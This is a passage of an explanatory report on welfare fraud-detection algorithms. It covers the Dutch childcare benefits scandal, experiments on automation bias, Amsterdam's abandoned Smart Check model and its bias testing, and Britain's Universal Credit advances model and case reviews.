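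Managers also had a warning from the National Ombudsman, who concluded in 2017 that the department's approach was disproportionately harsh. In July of that year the tax authority told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The department's director conceded in April 2019 that this was wrong or at least incomplete. As with Robodebt, the agency under investigation had given its overseer false information.

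A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy, reported in February 2024. It criticised the model for lacking statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias. It also found that officials had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. Amnesty found that the tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before it introduced the model. Dutch human rights assessments and public algorithm registers are now meant to prevent such omissions.

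The model influenced which parents the department checked, but the rules determined the consequences. Under proportionate rules, a wrongly flagged parent would have faced a delay and some paperwork, though the selection would still have been discriminatory. The rules also ruined many families whom the model never selected. Better oversight of the model, without changes to the rules, would therefore have prevented only a small part of the financial harm.

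### Three experiments on following a score

The old files do not show whether caseworkers trusted the model or acted on their own prejudices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested both possibilities in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. To detect automation bias, they tested whether people who had contrary evidence followed an algorithm's advice more often than a human expert's. They also tested for selective adherence, where people follow an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches their existing stereotypes.

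Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. Participants read that the score was 95% accurate. Half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced it, and the others read that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to follow.

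In the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or a common Moroccan one, El Amrani. The comparison includes only participants of Dutch descent, and the percentages below are the shares of them who dismissed that teacher.

| Participants | Algorithm's score | Experts' score | Moroccan surname | Dutch surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
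| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 12.3% | 8.6% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 8.3% |

None of the experiments found automation bias. Most participants went by the written evaluation, whether the score came from an algorithm or an expert. The small differences in the first two experiments could easily be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the experts.

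The evidence for selective adherence comes only from the second experiment, and it is weak. The difference between 12.3% and 8.6% is statistically significant if one tests only for an effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.083). It is also not significant among the participants who correctly recalled the details of the task, although that group was smaller.

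Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected an algorithm to make the bias worse, because it can make prejudice seem objective. Among participants who saw the experts' score, 12.9% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 6.2% the one with the Dutch surname. Among those who saw the algorithm's score, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The gap was smaller with the algorithm, though not significantly so, and the experiment offers very little evidence of selective adherence specific to algorithms.

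The civil servants did not show this bias. They were significantly less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname, and it made no clear difference whether the score came from an algorithm or from experts. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the government had resigned over the affair, and a third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of algorithms in government. The researchers think the scandal had most likely made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that they may have wanted to look fair, especially since the invitation came from a panel with government links.

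It is not possible to tell from the data which explanation is right. No comparable group of civil servants took the test before the scandal, and this group was older, and included a smaller share of women, than the Dutch civil service as a whole. The 498 who had not heard of public bodies using algorithms followed the algorithm's advice about as often as the experts' advice (6.9% against 8.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). This fits the idea that the affair, rather than a general dislike of computers, made the others less willing to follow the algorithm.

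Researchers can change only the surname in a vignette like this, which they cannot do with real files, so any difference in the answers must come from the name or from chance. But the participants made one imaginary decision, without a backlog, targets or a manager asking how much money they had recovered. They also saw the contrary evidence on the same screen as the score, whereas a Dutch benefits caseworker had to go and find it, and the missing reminders suggest that many made little effort to do so. The experiments tested how people weigh evidence they already have, which leaves out the kind of automation bias in which people never look for any. Every group saw a score, so the results cannot show how much a score by itself changes decisions.

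Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the affair as an example of selective adherence. The evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it, because neither the department's file study nor the institute's ratios compare how caseworkers treated Dutch and foreign applicants whom the model had flagged for similar reasons.

### How a family gets compensation

The compensation operation began in 2020, and about 69,000 people applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. A government announcement, Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (February 2026), explains that the compensation office makes a first check and then a full assessment of whether, and how badly, the department wronged the parent. The office has recognised more than 43,000 parents as wronged and finished the full assessment for all of them.

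Recognised parents get back the benefit that the department wrongly recovered, along with compensation for material and emotional damage. Each receives at least €30,000. The average after the full assessment is just over €40,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The government has also dealt with their debts and offers free legal aid and municipal support.

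When the cabinet announced a flat payment in January 2021, Amnesty objected that it ignored individual circumstances and offered no redress for discrimination. The full assessment does consider individual circumstances, but the objection about discrimination still applied in December 2024, when the department had not decided whether to compensate people solely because the model had selected them. Most of those people are not recognised victims.

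Some parents lost more than these payments cover, such as a home, a job or their health. They can claim for this further damage in two ways. MijnHerstel ("my recovery") is a government website where parents list their losses, preferably with help from a lawyer or someone they trust. Parents can instead tell their story to the Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which then works out the damage. Both routes use the same standard amounts and end in a settlement agreement. A parent with high medical costs or a lasting loss of income can afterwards ask for an individual calculation. This requires stricter proof of what caused the loss, so the result can be lower than the standard offer.

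The operation also covers children, former partners and surviving relatives. Child protection authorities had taken some of the children into care. The cabinet adopted measures for them in June 2025, after a committee report, and was still updating parliament on progress in September 2026 (1848.nl, *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)*, 2026).

The finance ministry expects the whole operation to cost no more than €11.6 billion and has budgeted €11.3 billion, according to answers it gave the upper house in March (Eerste Kamer, 2026). These figures are forecasts, not spending to date. The forecast comes to about €270,000 for each recognised parent, nearly seven times the average payment after the full assessment. The rest has to cover other costs, including debts, further damage, children and running the scheme.

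### Why repair takes so long

The department could stop a benefit because one letter went unanswered, but undoing the damage means establishing what happened to a family years ago, what it lost and whether the department was to blame. Australia could refund Robodebt's averaged debts as a group because one formula had produced them, whereas the Dutch debts came from many separate decisions. The compensation office also had to examine the claims of about 26,000 applicants whom it did not recognise as victims.

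Missing records have made this harder for parents. One man asked in 2021 for the government's complete file on him and, despite repeated promises, never got it. The office stopped supplying such files in December 2024, three months before the cabinet announced the change. In Welingelichte Kringen's *Ombudsman wil dat toeslagenouders beter geïnformeerd worden*, the National Ombudsman says parents and lawyers still receive important information late, incomplete or not at all.

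The scheme's design added to the delay. At first, many parents took claims for further damage to a committee that calculated each person's actual losses. By March 2026 about 9,000 parents were waiting for this committee, and at its pace the last would have waited 15 years. An advisory committee recommended the two routes with standard amounts in January 2025, about five years after the operation began. Objections to the full assessment go to a different office from claims for further damage. Some 7,400 parents had an objection pending in February 2026, and some did not want to sign a settlement until they had an answer.

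By March about 19,000 parents had claimed for further damage, and about 3,300 had received compensation for it. MijnHerstel has no queue and can produce an offer within a month. According to a parliamentary question by Moinat (2026), *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, parents may wait 180 days before the foundation starts on their claim, which then takes about three months. Four in five parents still choose the foundation, Hart van Nederland reports in *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. These parents, whom the government once ignored, may care more about being listened to than about getting the money quickly.

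The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. In September 2026 the state secretary warned that the government would miss this date unless the work sped up, and set up a taskforce to add capacity. The foundation was handling about 300 claims a month and needed to reach at least 675. At 300 a month, it would not finish until about the middle of 2029 if nobody switched to the website.

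## Amsterdam's Smart Check: bias tests before a welfare fraud model was launched

The Dutch tax authority introduced its childcare benefits model without assessing the risks to human rights. Amsterdam set out to do better with Smart Check, a machine-learning model that flagged applications for social assistance, the Dutch benefit of last resort, for investigation. The city's welfare department began designing it in 2019, tested it for bias, corrected it, piloted it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

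Outsiders know an unusual amount about the project because the city gave its code and internal papers to a group of investigative journalists. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real files and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

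### The design

A caseworker reads every application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home, sometimes unannounced. An investigation may delay payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, supplied for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and be fairer than its caseworkers. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

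Smart Check used 15 data points, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin. Amsterdam's older scorecard used education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender directly. Leaving such data out has a limited effect. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains that if the outcome is associated with, say, migration background, an accurate model will reproduce the association through the remaining data.

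The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate effect for each input variable (and sometimes for pairs of them) and adds them up. Staff could therefore see what had produced a score, unlike the caseworkers in the childcare benefits affair. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description in the Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and someone in another department made the decision. The city also trained staff and wrote instructions to counter automation bias.

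The model's training data were weaker than its design. They came from 3,400 past investigations, so they covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

### Who approved it, and who objected

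The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that speaks for benefit recipients, did not. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. They reduced the number of variables and dropped age in response to its criticism. In March 2022 the council nevertheless wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the model disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

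Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (July 2024) credits the council with "valuable input". The council did give valuable input on the variables, but its main advice was to stop. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the group was too emotional and feared another scandal.

Surveys suggest they were not alone in their distrust. In the American and British surveys that the Max Planck Society describes, people could choose a human decision after a longer wait, such as eight weeks, or a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30% higher risk of a wrongful refusal. Many accepted slightly more errors for a faster decision, but benefit recipients rejected the AI significantly more often than others did. Recipients made up about a fifth of the American sample and half of the British one.

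The researchers told some participants that they could appeal an AI decision to a human official, but this raised trust only slightly and did little to change people's basic view. Many British participants preferred a caseworker even if the AI was equally fast and accurate. The choices were hypothetical, concerned decisions rather than screening, and involved no Dutch recipients, but they give a city reason to take an objection like the council's seriously.

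Elected politicians had even less say. City council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. According to *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a report for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Amsterdam's audit office looked at Smart Check and found that the city's leaders were not making the hard political decisions about whether to use certain algorithms.

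### The first bias test

The team ran the trained model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. In May 2022, the team found that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

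The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, though, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

Whether a model is judged biased depends on which people are counted and what that count is divided by. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures of bias for the original model.

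| Measure | Calculation within each group | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The false discovery rate is 100% minus the precision, and it is the only one of the four measures that was worse for Dutch applicants. When the model flagged a Dutch applicant, the flag was wrong more often than for other applicants. The percentages also imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data, and 60% of the others, needed investigation. When these shares differ between groups, no model that wrongly flags anyone can equalise all four measures.

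An invented example shows the conflict. Groups A and B each make 1,000 applications, and 100 of A's and 200 of B's contain an error. At first the model finds 60% of the errors in each group, and half of its flags in each group are wrong. The agency then raises the threshold for group B until the model wrongly flags the same number of people there as in group A. With the higher threshold, the model finds only 90 of B's errors instead of 120.

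| | Group A | Group B at first | Group B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 240 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 12% | 24% | 15% |
| False positive share | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% | 7.5% |
| False discovery rate | 50% | 50% | 40% |

The false positive shares are now equal, but the false discovery rates, which were equal before, are not. The reason is arithmetic. In any group:

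false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d) × t

Here p is the share of applications with an error, d is the false discovery rate and t is the share of errors that the model finds. For group A this gives 1/9 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%, and for group B at first 1/4 × 1 × 0.6, or 15%. If two groups have the same d and t but a different p, their false positive rates must differ. Although a more accurate model cannot close all the gaps between groups, it can narrow several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes slightly too far in comparing the trade-off to whack-a-mole, where reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

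Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. The choice is defensible, and it was also practical, since the city only had to recheck the people it had flagged. To calculate a false positive rate, it would also have needed to know how many unflagged applications were correct. Weerts notes that this requires a random sample, and that inspectors may see little point in checking files that are almost certainly in order.

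However, the chosen measure has a weakness because it divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications contain errors. In the example, a correct application from group B is still more likely to be falsely flagged than one from group A (7.5% against 6.7%), even though the shares are equal.

None of these measures shows whether a difference is unlawful. Weerts explains that under Dutch law, if an agency's neutral-looking criteria disadvantage a protected group, the agency must show that it has a legitimate aim and that its method is suitable, necessary and proportionate. A less discriminatory alternative can count as reasonable even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well.

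### The correction

The team reweighted the training data because it knew the city would cancel the project if the bias remained. In an invented example, 60 of 100 past cases involving non-Western applicants needed investigation, against 40 of 100 involving Western applicants. Counting each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25 brings both totals to 50. Among the cases that did not need investigation, non-Western ones count for more and Western ones for less. A model trained on the weighted data no longer learns a link between nationality and the need for investigation. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

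In testing, the correction made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, and the city's internal tests found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too. The city did not notice because it had not tested for parenthood.

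Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, had warned officials about such effects. He pointed out that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Few Dutch agencies seem to trust these corrections. None of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed, all from public or semi-public bodies, reported using them.

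### The pilot and the decision to stop

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the city's register entry. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. It was barely better at finding applications that needed investigation, and its bias had changed direction.

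| Who made the selection | By nationality, more often wrongly flagged | By sex, more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in testing | Neither | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Accounts differ on whether a caseworker also screened each application during the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced caseworker screening, so the city could compare the model's results only with caseworkers' earlier record. The comparison is therefore rough.

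De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such a bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why the bias came back reversed

More than half of the cases the model had learned from needed investigation, so it probably gave ordinary applicants scores that were too high. Too many of them then scored above the threshold of 0.56 and were flagged. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved this by raising the threshold.

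The reversal is harder to explain. One likely cause is that the correction fitted the old cases better than the new ones. Reweighting cancelled out a link between nationality and error in the training data. If that link was weaker among the 2023 applicants, the same correction would overshoot and wrongly flag too many Dutch applicants. This does not easily explain the change between men and women, because the city had never corrected for sex.

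Staff judgement may have contributed to the gap, since investigators decided which flags were wrong and the definition was vague. Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot wrongly flagged 160 people, drawn from equal numbers of men and women, a 22% gap would mean 88 women and 72 men. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

Weerts objects to such corrections because a gap in error rates can have different causes, each needing a different remedy. If the model predicts less well for one group, more data may help. If that group really does make more mistakes, applicants may need clearer information. If staff labelled its members unfairly in the past, the data may need new labels. Amsterdam's reweighting closed the gap in the test results but did not establish its cause, so the city had little reason to expect the gap to stay closed.

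### The rights assessment and the public register

The city also completed a Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch), a questionnaire developed for the Dutch interior ministry. A team of officials answers questions about why they want the algorithm, what data and model they will use, and how staff will act on the output. They then work out which fundamental rights the algorithm affects, how seriously, and whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim. FRAIA guides discussion and is not an audit. Weerts's interviewees found it useful for mapping risks but said it lacked specific guidance on how to test for bias, and some said such frameworks could turn into checklists. The EU's AI Act also provides for a rights assessment.

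The national Algorithm Register, which opened in December 2022, is meant to let the public see what such systems do. Public bodies decide what to enter. By September 2025 it listed 1,074 algorithms, 662 of them used by municipalities. Bagchi found 66 entries from Amsterdam but none from Breda, which had searched for fraud in poor neighbourhoods without a legal basis. Rotterdam had 18 entries, although its own audit office counted at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms in the city. Bagchi also asked the ten largest municipalities for their impact assessments of fraud and risk-profiling algorithms. Some had not carried them out, and others had produced assessments that contained too little.

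Smart Check's entry in the register sets out the purpose, the data sources and each human step, and links to the data protection assessment. It names the FRAIA but does not link to it. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, about two years after the pilot ended. The entry marks the model as out of use, but still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. The pilot contradicted the second claim and cast serious doubt on the first.

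The entry for Avola, the rule-based tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for benefits, has a different fault. It disclosed that a FRAIA and a data protection assessment existed, but gave no details of either. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* reports on discussions of the entry with four municipal employees, two people from an ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. The civil society participants wanted to know who had carried out the assessments, when, and for which version of the software.

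The municipality let the researchers read the FRAIA itself. In response to a question about how the municipality measured Avola's errors, officials had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. Nobody was tracking the errors. Eight participants and one tool are a small basis for judging the whole register, but a claimant who believes that Avola makes a particular mistake could obtain the full assessment and still find no error rate to cite.

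### Whether the city was right to try

Amsterdam tested its model on a limited scale, found that it did not work and dropped it before it could harm many more people. That was an achievement compared with Robodebt, which ran for years after the first legal warning. But Amsterdam stopped mainly because it monitored the pilot and an alderman was willing to act on the results. The outside reviewers had approved the project, and the pre-launch test had caught a serious bias at first but then cleared a model that failed in use. The city discovered the failure only by using the model on real applicants, some of whom probably faced investigations that a caseworker would not have ordered.

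De Zwart does not consider this a success, because he thinks the city used every recommended safeguard on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He questions whether a government may judge people by data on past behaviour at all. The pilot could not settle that objection, whether or not it found bias. The evidence here for the narrower claim that such models cannot be made to work comes from one model with poor training data and a badly set threshold. Amsterdam never tried a model trained on a random sample of applications.

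In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts partly agrees with Amnesty International that the government might do better to stop using such algorithms altogether, but thinks they should be possible in some cases if agencies do them right. She doubts that this is efficient, given the cost of the experts and upkeep, and suggests that the money might be better spent on preventing fraud. De Zwart would rather have an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to assistance but have not applied. A false positive might then lead to an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit.

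Bodaar says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Its caseworkers have gone back to screening every application, although in the city's own test they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

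## Universal Credit in Britain: monitoring fraud models already in use

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found uneven results in a fraud model it had been running since 2022 and decided to keep it, whereas Amsterdam stopped its model when a pilot showed bias. The DWP model screens requests for advances on Universal Credit. DWP is also testing a second model, which would help choose existing claims for review.

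DWP spent £79.2 billion on Universal Credit in 2025–26 and overpaid an estimated 8.5% of it, down from 9.7% the year before, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. Most of the overpayments count as fraud, a label DWP applies whenever it suspects that a claimant meant to mislead, even without a conviction. Most of the fall in the overpayment rate came from less fraud over earnings, such as under-declared income from self-employment, so little of it can be due to a model that screens advances.

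### How the advances model works

New claimants can borrow money, called an advance, while they wait for their first Universal Credit payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, averaging about £570. It used to see claimants in person before it paid. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that within about 18 months of applications moving online, DWP suspected fraud in 100,000 claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

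The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) sets out how the model works. DWP trained it on past claims, and it scores each new request for an advance on the likelihood of fraud or error. If the score is above a threshold, DWP holds the payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request. The claimant may have to find more evidence. The caseworker then approves or refuses the advance. A refusal does not end the Universal Credit claim, and the claimant can still make another request.

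The caseworker doesn't see the score or know that the model sent the request. DWP also mixes in some requests that the model rated low-risk, partly to find the fraud it misses. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, by contrast, caseworkers knew that the system had marked an application as suspicious. DWP's design should reduce automation bias and make the caseworkers' verdicts a better test of the model. One drawback, shared with the Dutch system, is that caseworkers don't know what looked wrong. DWP's December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, has only "N/A" under required training.

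DWP reports that fraud is 2.9 times as common among requests the model rates high-risk as in a random sample. It describes that sample as a mix of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this means half and half, the ratio could not exceed 2, because the sample's fraud rate would be at least half the rate among high-risk requests. DWP may have weighted the results or drawn the same percentage from each group, but it does not say.

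Even if the true ratio is 2.9, most referrals could be wrong. DWP estimates that fraud and error accounted for up to £60 million of the £0.8 billion it advanced in 2024–25, or 7.5%. If about 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, a model 2.9 times as good as chance would be right in about 22% of its referrals, and nearly four in five would delay an honest claimant. This is a rough guide, because the share of money lost may differ from the share of requests that are fraudulent.

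### What the fairness analysis found

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in July 2025, was its first detailed analysis of how the model treats different groups. It compared how often the model referred each group's requests, and how often caseworkers then refused the advance, which DWP counts as a correct referral. The table gives each group's rate divided by the comparison group's, so 2 means twice as often.

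| Group | Comparison group | Referred by the model | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
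| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 is less alarming than it looks, because people over 65 can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances and made up 0.1% of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying. The model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and their referrals were correct little more than half as often as those of the younger group.

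DWP regards a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it. The model did badly on this test for claimants over 44 and non-UK nationals, and well for couples and people who reported an illness. The test is strange because DWP counts the result for couples as good even though a referral of a couple was only a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single claimant. The result passes because the model also referred couples slightly less often.

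Whether the result for non-UK nationals is fair depends on the measure used, as it did in Amsterdam. Precision was about the same as for UK nationals, which some people would call fair. But non-UK nationals were referred 2.27 times as often, so with the same precision they were also about 2.3 times as likely to be referred by mistake, which is the measure Amsterdam tried to equalise.

DWP argues that a disparity does not necessarily mean that one group commits more fraud, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances and may imitate a particular kind of claimant. That may well be right, but honest claimants of that kind still face the extra checks.

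The label "correct" can also be wrong, because a claimant who could not find the evidence in time may be counted as a fraud that the model caught. The National Audit Office notes that DWP feeds review outcomes back into the algorithm, so such a mistake could influence later scores.

DWP tested only age among the nine characteristics that the Equality Act 2010 protects. It relies on an optional questionnaire for the others, and too few of the people the model referred had answered it to meet DWP's 70% threshold. The Act defines race to include nationality, so DWP's statement that nationality is not a protected characteristic is misleading. Amnesty International told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That goes a little far, because DWP could survey a sample of claimants, whether referred or not, and follow up those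 who did not reply.

In the 2024–25 figures, people who reported an illness were much less likely than others to be referred, though some accounts of the model's bias include disabled people among those it flags too often. Illness is not legally the same as disability, and an earlier analysis found a disparity related to disability.

### Why a fair decision does not undo unequal selection

Suppose 10,000 honest people in each of two groups ask for an advance. The model refers 200 people from the first group and 450 from the second for checks, and caseworkers approve them all. The final decisions are the same for both groups, but more than twice as many people in the second group have had to wait and look for documents. The caseworkers could not have prevented this, because the model had already selected whom to check.

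The wait for an advance is usually short. Claimants whom the model referred and a caseworker approved had a median delay of one day, while requests that passed without a fraud check were usually paid the same day. Some people must have waited longer, and even one day matters to someone who has asked for an advance to buy food. Still, the harm is far smaller than in the Netherlands, where new applicants got nothing until a manual check was finished.

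DWP gave four reasons for keeping the model: a human always decides, the results for some groups were good, the delay is short, and the model works better than random checks. The short delay is a good reason, but the human decision is a weak one because it guards against wrongful refusals, whereas the analysis had found unequal referrals. DWP also points out that the alternative to selecting people is checking everyone, which would burden far more honest claimants.

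The model has not been compared with a better version of itself. Referrals of people aged 55 to 65 were wrong unusually often, so DWP could probably drop the weakest of these referrals and miss little fraud. It could also test the model without age, the only protected characteristic among its inputs. DWP includes age because it can affect the size of an advance.

The model saved an estimated £4.4 million from 2022–23 to 2024–25, and caseworkers rejected about 7,000 of the requests it had referred. DWP does not know what the model cost, because it cannot separate that from its other spending on data analytics. It says that its controls as a whole prevented much more fraud indirectly. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the small savings raise questions about whether the model is proportionate. We agree, especially as DWP had cited the scale of advances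 fraud to justify it.

DWP promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published in September, is about DWP's assessment of the model's effectiveness.

### Targeted Case Reviews

The second model is for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff recheck claims that are already being paid. DWP began these reviews in February 2022 with seven agents. By early 2025 it had several thousand, including about 2,600 employed by the outsourcing company TP.

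An agent first looks at the claim and asks for evidence, which the claimant has two weeks to provide. DWP can suspend payments if the claimant misses the deadline. The agent then interviews the claimant by phone and arranges for DWP to correct any overpayment or underpayment. TP's agents can gather evidence, but must pass any decision about entitlement to DWP staff. Agents can also send reminders, arrange extra support, or pause a review if the claimant is in hospital.

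At the time of the National Audit Office's 2025 report, DWP chose cases for review by simple rules or at random. In 2026 it confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help choose them, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports. DWP's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

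In the same article, a DWP spokesperson says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion, while the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21% of them find a payment error. Both figures can be true, because the first is an amount of money and the second is a share of reviews.

The 21% agrees with DWP's own records. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) shows that staff had completed 1,149,940 reviews by March 2025. They found 243,600 incorrect claims and nothing to correct in the other 906,000 or so. Some claimants with incorrect claims had been getting too little, so the share of reviews that found an overpayment may be below 21%.

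The savings figure is partly a forecast, because DWP adds the past overpayments it finds to the future ones it estimates it has prevented. In a hypothetical case, a review finds that someone was overpaid by £100 a month for six months. If DWP assumes the error would have lasted another year, it counts £1,800 in savings, of which £1,200 is based on that assumption. The National Audit Office reports that DWP changed some of its assumptions in 2023–24, so that each overpayment detected from 2024–25 onwards counted for more.

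The reported savings also depend on when DWP counts them. For reviews up to March 2025, it reports £1,168 million if it counts savings when staff found the error, but £581 million if it counts them when the prevented payments would have gone out. The £1.7 billion could be a later total on either basis. The reviews had cost about £358 million by March 2025, so they seem to have paid for themselves even on the lower figure, though this leaves out the claimants' time and worry.

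Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants for the first empirical study of these reviews. Meers, who also speaks for the Administrative Fairness Lab, says most people under review turn out to have received the right amount, but must go through weeks of stress and the threat of losing income to prove it. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* quotes him and reports that the Lab wants DWP to review nobody more than once a year, explain the reason for a review, and stop demanding large amounts of paperwork at short notice.

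### What would show that the new model is better

It is unclear how well the existing rules work. In 2024–25, targeted reviews found errors in 20% of claims, while the random sample behind DWP's annual fraud statistics found them in 24%. Targeted reviews therefore appear to find errors less often than random selection, but DWP says the random sample counts errors as small as 10p, whereas the reviews look for larger ones. It also says that targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error than random selection. If that refers to the same kind of review, random reviews would find errors in only 8 to 12% of claims, depending on the year.

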